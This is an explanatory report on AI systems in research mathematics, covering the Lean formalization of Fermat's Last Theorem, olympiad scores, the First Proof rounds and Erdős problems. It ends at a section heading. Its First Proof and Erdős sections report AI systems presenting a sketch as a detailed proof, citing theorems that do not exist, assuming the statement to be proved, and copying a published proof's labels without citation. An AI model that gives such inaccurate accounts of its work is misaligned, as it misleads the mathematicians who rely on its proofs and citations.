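According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The theorem takes one line to state in Lean, but Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof relies on a large part of modern number theory. In his talk *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard says that he and several collaborators spent most of 2025 defining one space of automorphic forms, a type of highly symmetric function, and working to show that it was finite-dimensional. Mathematicians had known that result since the 1960s.

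From 7 to 17 August 2026, a team of Claude agents formalized the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic credits the project to its researcher Tianyi Peng, whose group at Columbia University builds formalization tools. People on the project sometimes suggested priorities, but they wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line goal, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. The agents had a detailed exposition of the proof to follow, and they adapted 106 files from earlier human projects.

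The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and Shuze Chen built with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha (DAPLab, 2026). An agent posts a statement to a shared graph, and other agents usually check whether it is true as written. Another agent can then prove it from simpler statements, even if those don't have proofs yet. The theorem is complete when every statement it depends on has been proved. This let dozens of agents work in parallel, often much faster than they expected. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents planned one to three weeks for the rest of the proof of a major theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening.

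The formalization has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. Two independent tools accepted it. Buzzard also compiled it and ran Comparator on it himself, as he describes in *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. He considers the formalization uninformative about the mathematics, because number theorists already trusted the proof, but very informative about what automatic formalization can do.

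Anthropic did not publish the cost, but it disclosed that the agents produced about six billion output tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimated the cost at $300,000, using the $50 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for a comparable model. The estimate leaves out input tokens, and Anthropic's own costs per token are presumably lower than its prices. Buzzard's grant is £1 million over five years, but it also pays for contributions to Mathlib and a guide to the modern proof.

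The $300,000 total works out to about $10 per theorem. The $300 limit that Adamczewski and Bloom set for each conjecture would pay for about 30 such theorems, with nothing left for finding the new argument. A test at that budget can therefore fail because of missing background, even though a large laboratory could easily pay to fill the gap.

Individual mathematicians can carry out smaller projects. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) lists results on partial differential equations that he and his collaborators formalized in two to three weeks that autumn.

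| Result | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | 11 days | 13 million |
| Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes (Anthropic) | 3 days | Not disclosed |
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem on fluid flow (Armstrong) | About 48 hours | 414,000 |
| Two further regularity theorems on fluid flow (Armstrong) | About 48 hours | 208,000 |
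| A 145-page research paper on diffusion (Armstrong) | About 36 hours | 270,000 |

Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions for Vinogradov's theorem. The line counts measure how much material each project had to create, but they overstate the gaps in Mathlib because AI-written code tends to be long and repetitive.

### What entered the shared library

The Next Web reported that none of the 13 million lines could enter Mathlib in their original form. Claude's own assessment, which Anthropic published, gives several reasons. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. More than 900 files exceed Mathlib's length limit. When Anthropic moved the proof to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the main proof files needed individual repairs.

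The content is also narrower than Mathlib requires, because the agents proved several famous theorems only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the original papers. The exposition Claude followed calls an elliptic curve modular if it satisfies any of several equivalent geometric conditions. The Lean code instead requires certain numbers attached to the curve to match the coefficients of a modular form, and Asher found no formal proof connecting the two definitions.

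This doesn't weaken the final result, because the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't involve modularity. It does mean that anyone formalizing a different theorem about modular curves can't simply cite this one. Claude's assessment suggests that mathematicians could use the files as a reference for writing proper library versions of the new definitions. But Mathlib already has between 2,600 and 3,000 proposed changes waiting, does not accept reviews by AI, and expects contributors to understand everything they submit. Its growth depends on human reviewers' time, and so far AI has used up more of that time than it has saved.

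### Whether formal coverage will remain a limit

One view is that limited formal coverage will hold back automated research for a long time. Mathlib took years to reach its present size and still barely covers many research topics. AutoformBench shows that missing background still determines which theorems the best models can formalize, and mathematicians disagree about how fast to fill the gaps. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but warn that a badly run one would probably do "lasting damage".

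The opposite view is that AI will remove the limit within a few years, and recent events favor it. Armstrong says formalizing research-level mathematics went from possible to easy in six months. Alonso (2026), in *Weekly reads*, lists an AI-assisted formalization of the Poincaré conjecture in October. Later that month the company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which Alonso describes as the longest proof in mathematical history. In November Alonso listed a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a huge reference work on algebraic geometry. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says mathematicians can now verify their own papers with a subscription to a leading model.

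The second view is probably right about proofs. Background material inside a proof doesn't have to be elegant, general or easy to read, because Lean checks every step and the statement of the final theorem doesn't depend on that material. AI systems can therefore build whatever is missing without waiting for Mathlib. The remaining obstacle is cost. If the price of this work fell tenfold each year, a project like the Fermat proof would cost about $3,000 after two years.

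Statements still need human review, because the definitions in a statement determine what the theorem means. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, offer prompts for formalizing papers of up to 150 pages that need no background beyond Mathlib, but they still advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements. AI can draft the statements quickly. An automatic pipeline wrote all 18 new statements Bloom needed for his test, but he reviewed each one himself.

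The 1,642 open statements in Formal Conjectures equal about four months of new conjectures at the estimated rate of 420 a month. The collection grew by about 800 statements a month from May to November. If 22% of the additions were open problems, as in the collection as a whole, it gained about 180 open statements a month, and human review at this pace would cover less than half of the new conjectures. AI reviewers could review the rest, and Yao and colleagues already relied on them for their benchmark, but nobody has yet shown that they catch subtle errors in long chains of definitions as reliably as specialists do.

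## From olympiad medals to research questions: First Proof and FrontierMath

The first AI systems to reach medal-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) needed people to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean. A year later, language models could write proofs in ordinary prose at gold-medal level. Olympiad problems already have solutions, so they add nothing to the headroom for automated research. The medals matter here only if they predict how AI systems will do on questions that researchers want answered, and mathematicians have been testing this since early 2026.

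### Olympiad results from 2024 to 2026

The IMO is an annual contest for students under 20. Contestants get six problems over two days, with 4.5 hours each day. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

| Year | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Experts translated the problems; two to three days of computation |
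| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini | 35 | Natural language, within the contest's time limit |
| 2025 | An OpenAI general-purpose model | 35 | Natural language, not an official entry |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 and Huawei's Celia | 42 | Time limit set by the organizers, no human help |

The 2024 score was one point short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind (2025) credits the next year's improvement to a model that worked directly from the official problem descriptions. The IMO certified Google's result but not OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

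*RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credits Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) with the first perfect score by an AI model. Huawei announced a perfect score the same week. Only seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The investor Deedy Das tried the 2026 problems on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported a perfect 42 points for all four.

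Formal provers solved most of the problems in their main contest benchmarks at about the same time. miniF2F consists mostly of school-level contest problems, and PutnamBench comes from an annual contest for North American undergraduates. ByteDance's Seed-Prover had solved nearly all of miniF2F and about half of PutnamBench by July 2025. Its successor solved 88% of PutnamBench that December.

Much of this success comes from large-scale search and checking. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how Nvidia's Nemotron models can use this approach. In the single-model tests, the model writes 128 proofs of a problem and grades each distinct proof 64 times. It accepts a proof only if at least 60 of the grades are readable and every readable grade is favorable. If no proof passes, the model uses its 32 best attempts to write another 128, for up to eight rounds. The first round alone can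 require 8,192 gradings, which is practical when a proof is a page or two long.

### What separates an olympiad problem from research

Olympiad contestants get an average of 90 minutes per problem, but they have advantages that researchers usually lack. They know that a short solution exists and that it needs no advanced theory, so they can abandon any approach that becomes long or technical. The problem statement is self-contained, and a committee has already decided that the question is worth asking.

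They also have to find their own intermediate steps. As Litt observed, finding the right lemma is often the harder part, so a test that supplies the lemma removes much of the difficulty.

One example is a problem by Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, used in a test of AI systems that *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes. Several coins each land heads with probability *p*, and their weights add up to 1. When all the coins are tossed, the total weight of those that land heads is *p* on average. For which values of *p* is the chance that this total is at least *p* itself at least *p*, whatever the weights?

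Some values of *p* are easy to rule out. With *p* = 0.4 and three coins of weight 1/3, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two coins land heads. The chance of that is 0.352, which is too low. Similar examples, which a good olympiad contestant could find, rule out every value between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2.

Small values of *p* are much harder. Milojević and Sudakov made progress by noticing a link to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is almost 40 years old and doesn't involve probability. For a list of numbers with a nonnegative sum, the conjecture gives a minimum for how many groups of a certain size also have a nonnegative sum. A known partial result on this conjecture settles the coin problem for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Milojević and Sudakov consider noticing the link the most important part of their proof.

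None of the four AI systems in the test noticed it. One came very close. It reduced the coin problem to a special case of the conjecture but did not recognize the conjecture, so it missed the published result that would have taken it further.

### FrontierMath: research difficulty with answers a program can check

The problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath fall somewhere between olympiad problems and research questions. Mathematicians wrote them for the benchmark, and a typical one takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, while the hardest take days. But every problem has a known answer, usually a number or a formula, that a program can check.

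According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a model can reason and run Python code, using up to a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), and then submits a short program that returns its answer. It doesn't have to prove the answer, so a model that correctly guesses a pattern from a few small cases gets the same point as one that works out why the pattern holds.

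The benchmark originally had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, Epoch AI released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12. These changes affected 42% of the original 350 problems, even though expert mathematicians had vetted them. The new version has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4.

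The errors had little effect on scores when Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024, because leading models solved less than 2% of the problems, but they can greatly lower the scores of strong models. If every error had made the stored answer wrong, a perfect solver could have scored at most 58% on the old version. The true limit was probably higher, since an error in a problem doesn't always change its answer, but scores from before June 2026 are likely too low and are not directly comparable with later ones. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which complicates comparisons between its models and others.

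### First Proof's first round

Eleven mathematicians started First Proof to test AI systems on real research questions that require proofs. Each question in the first round came up in the work of one of the mathematicians, who had solved it in about five pages or less but had not published the solution. A model could therefore search the web freely without finding the answer.

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes most of its ten questions as lemmas from larger works whose main results were beyond the AI systems of the time. The team tried roughly 20 questions on public models before choosing the ten, partly to find the limits of what the models could do. They published the questions in early February 2026 and the solutions on 13 February.

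In the group's own tests, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think produced essentially correct answers to two questions, 9 and 10. Question 10 asked for a faster way to solve a large system of equations that arises from incomplete data. Tamara Kolda, who contributed it, found the model's method more efficient than the official solution, then discovered the method's main idea in an earlier paper. Question 9 was a variant of a theorem that its contributor had published in 2024.

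The wrong answers often sidestepped the question. Lauren Williams asked for a random process with a particular long-run distribution, and ruled out processes whose rules use the formula for that distribution. The models proposed a standard construction whose rules use that formula. On another question, a model relied on a brief sketch from the contributor's homepage and called it a detailed proof.

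Companies had better results with their internal systems. OpenAI judged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that its model had probably solved five of the ten problems (4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved six (2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10) according to most of the experts who assessed its work, though they disagreed about problem 8. Aletheia produced two proofs for problem 7, and *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) treats one as valid and the other as containing a well-hidden fatal error. If all these judgments are right, AI solved all the problems except 1 and 3.

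These results don't establish a solve rate for autonomous work. OpenAI's researchers sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. OpenAI also considered its solution to problem 2 probably correct until it read the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Nature reported that the First Proof team did not officially verify the results and had no independent way to check how much help the systems had received.

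### The second round

For the second round, the organizers ran all the tests themselves. They chose ten new problems, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. The contributors first tried their problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and the models solved none of the ten. The solve rates below are therefore for problems that AI had already failed to solve in a quick attempt.

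Four systems had 24 hours and no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to plan, attempt and check a proof. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 anonymous submissions, with two or three referees for each. A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or if its errors were so minor that a referee would trust a specialist to fix them without another review.

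| System | Problems passed | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 submissions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil submitted only nine solutions because OpenAI's servers failed repeatedly while it was working on problem 6, as *ProofCouncil* (2026) explains. The organizers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed that problem too. Technical faults also affected Momus.

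ProofCouncil used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as its main model, so comparing their results gives a rough idea of how much the extra computing helped. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much and passed one more problem, or two more if we assume it would have passed problem 6. Among the other problems, it passed two that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone did not.

The contributors recorded how long their problems took them, or how long they expected a specialist to need. The systems' success was not closely related to these times.

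| Problem | Human effort | Passing submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a newly defined space can shrink to a point | 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| An example in computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| An inequality about maps between four-dimensional boxes | 2 weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| A property of certain von Neumann algebras | 2 to 3 weeks (estimate for a strong graduate student) | 0 of 4 |
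| The long-run behavior of a random heat equation | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| A property of lattices built from trees | 4 to 5 months | 2 of 3 |

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved the lattice problem for $11, while no system made substantial progress on the four-dimensional boxes problem, which had taken Larry Guth the equivalent of three or four full working days. Human effort is therefore a poor guide to which open problems AI can solve. For a few dollars, a model may solve a problem that took people months, yet it may fail at every tested budget on one that took them less time.

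### Which predicted gaps appeared

The systems mostly did not struggle with definitions they had never seen. The first problem in the table used a new construction, and its contributor thought the main difficulty was understanding the definition, but all four systems found a counterexample.

The systems also did more than repeat known arguments. ProofCouncil's proof about the heat equation differed from the human one, established a stronger intermediate result and impressed the referees. Still, the systems tended to do best on problems that resembled published results. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof about paper Möbius bands. Some of these solutions copied the labels from his diagrams without citing the paper, which the organizers said would count as plagiarism in a human submission.

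The gap that Litt's observation suggests did appear. According to the referees, the systems often wrote out routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hardest one. In an extreme case, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro derived its answer to Guth's problem from a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Guth, which contains no such theorem.

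Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* described the models as useful but deeply flawed assistants. Later systems have done better on the same ten problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that the Ansatz system, with no web access, solved nine completely and passed the coin problem with a partial answer. The grading compared Ansatz's solutions with the published answers and referee summaries, so this result is weaker evidence than a pass from the original referees.

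### The third round

In October 2026 the organizers tested five systems on ten more problems, this time ones whose human proofs ran up to 12 pages. Each system again had 24 hours and no human help. Wrong solutions could now receive negative scores, so a system could score higher by submitting nothing than by submitting a bad proof.

First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system, where "correct", as before, allows for small, easily fixed errors. The announcement describes both scores as two higher than in June, but for ProofCouncil this is true only if one counts the problem it lost to server errors.

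The increase is encouraging, but each round has only ten problems. If the problems were a random sample, a system that solved five of ten could have a true solve rate from about 19% to 81%, and one that solved seven could have a true rate from about 35% to 93% (exact 95% intervals). The problems and the scoring also changed between rounds, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against combining the two rounds into a single success rate.

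Some solutions were still poorly cited or poorly written. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for writing quality. These faults make a proof harder to check and to place in the literature, even when it is correct.

### How well olympiad success predicted research success

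Measured by dates alone, olympiad gold was a useful early sign.

| Date | Result | Months after gold |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Two AI systems reach gold-medal level at the IMO | 0 |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's internal model probably solves five First Proof problems, with some human supervision | 7 |
| May 2026 | An OpenAI system disproves the unit distance conjecture | 10 |
| June 2026 | Autonomous systems pass seven of ten First Proof problems between them | 11 |
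| October 2026 | ProofCouncil alone solves nine of ten | 15 |

These results came in a surprising order if one expects AI to progress from contests to lemmas to famous problems. An AI system first disproved a conjecture that mathematicians had studied for decades. The second-round results came three weeks later, and no system had proved Guth's proposition. The first perfect IMO scores came later still. The order arose partly because OpenAI's internal models were ahead of the public ones that First Proof tested, and partly because companies choose which results to announce, while First Proof reports every one.

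Olympiad scores are much less useful for comparing models. Das reported a perfect score of 42 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists Kimi K3 as the base model of Humanize, a harness First Proof tested that October. Humanize cost about $2,000, and all its submissions contained major errors. Reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was ten months old. OpenAI's model also had a perfect score in Das's test, but GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the research problems.

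The comparison is imperfect because Das's test was informal and a different harness might have got more out of Kimi K3. But a difference of seven problems out of ten is hard to attribute to the harness alone. A likely reason for the gap is that a model can train on thousands of past contest problems with known solutions, whereas research requires knowing a large literature and noticing when a long argument has failed.

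### The sceptics' case in early 2026

In February 2026 there were good reasons to doubt that olympiad medals were strong evidence of research ability. Public models had solved two of First Proof's ten questions, and both solutions were close to published work. Litt told Scientific American that he had expected about two or three correct solutions from public models. Company systems had done better, but nobody outside the companies could verify how much help the systems had received. The questions were also mostly lemmas, many not important enough to publish on their own.

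The organizers controlled every run in the later rounds, which resolved the doubt about human help. Tao used First Proof as his only example when discussing what AI can do in research mathematics. The unit distance result showed that AI could also settle questions much more important than a lemma. The objection that AI only adapts published work is weaker now but still partly right, since systems in the second round did best when a similar proof already existed.

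Even if AI could only prove lemmas, the headroom would be large. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might create and solve a few questions like those in First Proof each year. At three each, 10,000 mathematicians would produce 30,000 a year. GPT-6 Astra cost $3.60 per problem in October, so one attempt at each would cost about $108,000. Almost none of these lemmas appear on lists of open problems, because mathematicians come up with them and solve them in the course of other work.

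However, someone has to come up with the lemmas first. First Proof does not test whether AI can do this, and in June 2026 its organizers had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. They consider producing these at least as important as proving the conjectures. If AI remains much better at proving lemmas than at finding them, how many good lemmas mathematicians can supply will limit how much of this headroom AI can use.

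## The Erdős problems: what AI solved on one public list

A published list of open problems saves AI systems from having to find questions. AI companies and hobbyists have focused particularly on one list, a website that Thomas Bloom launched in 2023 to collect the problems of Paul Erdős (1913–1996). Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, and offered money for answers to some of them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom started the list for his own use because he struggled to keep track of which problems had been solved. He hoped that modern techniques would solve many of the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems".

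### What the list counts

Smithsonian magazine quotes Bloom as saying that he marks a problem as open if he doesn't know of a paper that solves it. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) says that in practice the label means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and found none. The label doesn't show whether anyone has tried to solve the problem.

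The five counts in the table below come from these sources, earliest first: a MetaFilter post by escabeche (2024), *You won't remember all my Erdős problems*; *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*; Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*; Quanta Magazine; and Willems, *Erdős problems in the AI era*.

| Date | Problems | Resolved | Open |
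|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 589 | 159 | 430 |
| 31 October 2025 | 1,105 | 420 | 685 |
| January 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | 696 |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 |
| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 645 |

The number of resolved problems on the list rose by 156 in the year to October 2026. This increase doesn't measure how many problems people and AI systems solved that year, because the list also grew by 116 problems, some of which may already have had solutions. The number of open problems fell by 40, so at least 40 must have moved from open to resolved, some of them only because someone found an old solution.

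Of the 645 open problems, Willems counts 593 as completely open. A single finite example could settle another 32 in one direction. Twelve involve the limits of the standard axioms, including three that mathematicians have shown to be independent of them.

### Solutions in forgotten papers

AI's first contributions to the list were literature searches. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* recounts that the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing Bloom's website in October 2025. Sawhney and Mark Sellke then used GPT-5 to look for published solutions to problems marked as open. It found ten, but an OpenAI vice president announced them as solutions to unsolved Erdős problems.

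Others made the same mistake with proofs that AI had written. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of problem #333, about sums of sets of integers. He and his friend Liam Price believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

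Such solutions can be hard to find because their authors may not have known they were solving an Erdős problem. Feng and colleagues report that a passing remark in a 1981 paper answers #1089, and that #397 is a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. Finding these solutions makes the list more accurate, but it also shows that the list had overstated the headroom.

### An autonomous solution to a little-studied problem

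Barreto and Price had more success with #728 in January 2026. The problem is about factorials, where *n*! means 1 × 2 × … × *n*. For some whole numbers, *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!. For example, when *a* = 3, *b* = 5 and *n* = 6, 3! × 5! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440. The question is whether this can happen when *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by an amount that grows like the logarithm of *n*. Solutions in which *a* or *b* is nearly as large as *n* don't count, because they can be trivial.

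The website's original wording of the problem was vague, and GPT-5.2 Pro's first proof solved a version that Erdős might not have intended. After further exchanges, the model produced a new argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned it into a Lean proof on 6 January. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the problem as the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature.

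People still chose the problem and decided which version of it counted. Barreto and Price had also learned that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make problems seem easier. None of this supplied a mathematical idea. But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls #728 minor and says it was solved with known methods, and Feng and colleagues think earlier work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance inspired the argument.

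### A new method for primitive sets

A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another, as in {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős gave each number *a* in such a set the weight 1/(*a* log *a*) and asked how large the total could be. Problem #164 is the claim that the primes have the largest total of any primitive set, about 1.6366. Problem #1196 is whether the total is at most about 1 when the set contains only very large numbers.

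Price, who was 23 and had no advanced training in mathematics, got a solution to #1196 from ChatGPT in April 2026. Specialists who had tried the problem usually began by rephrasing it in the language of probability, according to *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026). ChatGPT kept to whole numbers, but its argument implicitly connected them to probability in a way that Tao found notable. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who has worked on primitive sets, compared the approach to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". Litt, who had not been impressed by AI's earlier Erdős solutions, called this one "reasonably interesting".

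Math, Inc. used its Gauss agent to check the proof in about 4,000 lines of Lean, according to *LeanMarathon* (2026). Price and Barreto then wrote a paper with Tao, Lichtman and others that also contains results on the related problems #164 and #1217. The evidence of depth is better for the solution to #1196 than for the solution to #728, because mathematicians found further uses for the method behind #1196 within weeks.

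### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, number 90 on Bloom's list. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* uses nine points as an example. In a straight line they make eight such pairs, and in a three-by-three grid they make 12. A better arrangement uses three copies of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, shifted so that each set of matching corners forms another triangle of the same size, at a different angle. Each point is then one unit from four others, which makes 18 pairs.

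For large *n*, Erdős used a fine grid. If neighboring points are 1/5 apart, a point far from the edge has 12 others at distance exactly 1. Four are five steps away along a row or column. The other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, which is also a distance of 1 because 3² + 4² = 5². Well-chosen finer grids put more points at distance 1 from each point, but that number grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of *n*. In 1946, Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. If he was right, the number of pairs at distance 1 would stay below *n*^1.01 for large enough *n*, and the same would hold for *n*^1.001 and every other fixed power above 1.

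The model's counterexample generalizes this grid. The point (*a*, *b*) represents the complex number *a* + *bi*. Two points are one unit apart if their difference is a number of length 1, such as (3 + 4*i*)/5. This number comes from factoring the prime 5 into 2 + *i* and 2 − *i* and dividing the first factor by the second. Getting many more numbers of length 1 this way requires larger denominators, and so finer grids with more points.

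The proof replaces these complex numbers with larger number systems called number fields, each with a degree that measures its size. In a field of high degree, one prime can split into many factors, and combining these in different ways can produce exponentially more length-1 numbers as the degree rises. But the field's version of the whole numbers usually becomes more spread out at the same time, which can cancel the gain.

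Class field theory provides fields that avoid this problem. Mathematicians building on 1964 work by Golod and Shafarevich can construct an infinite tower of fields, each containing the one before, in which the spread stays bounded and chosen primes keep splitting completely. The whole numbers of such a field form a lattice in a high-dimensional space. The proof scales this lattice, takes the points in a bounded region, and projects them onto a plane in a way that keeps the required distances equal to 1.

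Both the number of points and the average number of partners then grow exponentially. If a field of degree 2*f* gives *A^f* points with an average of *B^f* partners each, where *B* is greater than 1, then the average number of partners is the number of points raised to the fixed power log *B*/log *A*. Any fixed power above 0 would refute the conjecture.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which this power is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of the coauthors, later raised it to more than 0.014, according to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). Even with a power of 0.014, the guaranteed number of partners doubles only when the number of points grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹. The true maximum is still unknown, and the best upper bound on the number of pairs, from 1984, grows like *n*^(4/3).

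The model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to improve the write-up. Most of the ingredients, including the towers with splitting primes, were already in the literature. The new step was to let the degree of the field grow without limit. Bloom thinks the result shows that number theory has more to contribute to discrete geometry than people suspected, though the result offers no powerful new geometric tools. Bloom and other mathematicians soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, the sum-product conjecture, for real numbers.

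### Two sweeps that reported failures

The solutions above became known because they succeeded, but two Google DeepMind teams also reported how many problems they attempted. From 2 to 9 December 2025, the first team ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked as open. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary language, checked them itself, and returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Feng and colleagues set aside 12 as ambiguous and graded the other 200. They found 137 fundamentally wrong and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem Erdős had meant.

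Eight of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia found five of the published solutions and came up with its own proofs for the other three. The remaining five results seemed to be new, but three settled only part of a problem. The team had earlier counted nine new results, and later accounts give four. The team judged that none of the five deserved a research paper by itself, though people and AI later extended the solution to #1051 into a paper.

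*From Solvers to Research* points out that the 13 successes don't give a solve rate of 13 in 700, because they mix new solutions with old ones and not all 700 problems were really open. The new results come to 0.7% of the attempts. Expert time was a large part of the effort. The longest and hardest step was checking whether a solution was already published and whether it answered the intended question.

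The second sweep used Lean to avoid most of the work of checking proofs. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, in which a language model drafts Lean proofs and uses Lean's error messages to improve them. The full version also ranks partial proofs, builds on the promising ones and passes smaller steps to AlphaProof. The team ran it on all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems then available, and it resolved nine (2.5%).

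| | Aletheia | AlphaProof Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 700 problems marked as open | 353 statements in Lean |
| Proof checking | AI, then people | Lean |
| Apparently new results | 5, including 3 partial solutions | 9 statements from 7 problems |
| New results per 100 attempts | 0.7 | 2.5 |

The rates don't show which system was better, because the second sweep covered statements that volunteers had already formalized, and one problem could have several statements. Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the seven problems unambiguously resolved.

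One of the four is #125, which had been open since 1996. Let *A* be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and *B* the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums of a number from *A* and a number from *B* keep filling at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers. The largest member of *A* below 3⁵ = 243 is 121, and the largest member of *B* below 4⁴ = 256 is 85, so no sum falls between 207 and 242. Similar gaps appear wherever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. The system's proof combines these gaps at larger and larger scales to show that the share drops arbitrarily close to zero.

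Each solution cost a few hundred dollars to find, not counting failed attempts. If each of the 353 attempts had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per resolved statement. The true figure may well be higher, since the system could keep working on an unsolved problem for up to 3,000 rounds.

In a sample of the failures, the system often reduced the problem to one unproved lemma that restated it in slightly different words. It also relied on "known" results that don't exist. In a later test, a much simpler system, which only alternated between the language model and Lean, also solved all nine statements, though at higher cost on the hardest. Versions with smaller models solved none, which suggests that the strength of the model mattered more than the rest of the system.

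### Whether AI took only the easy problems

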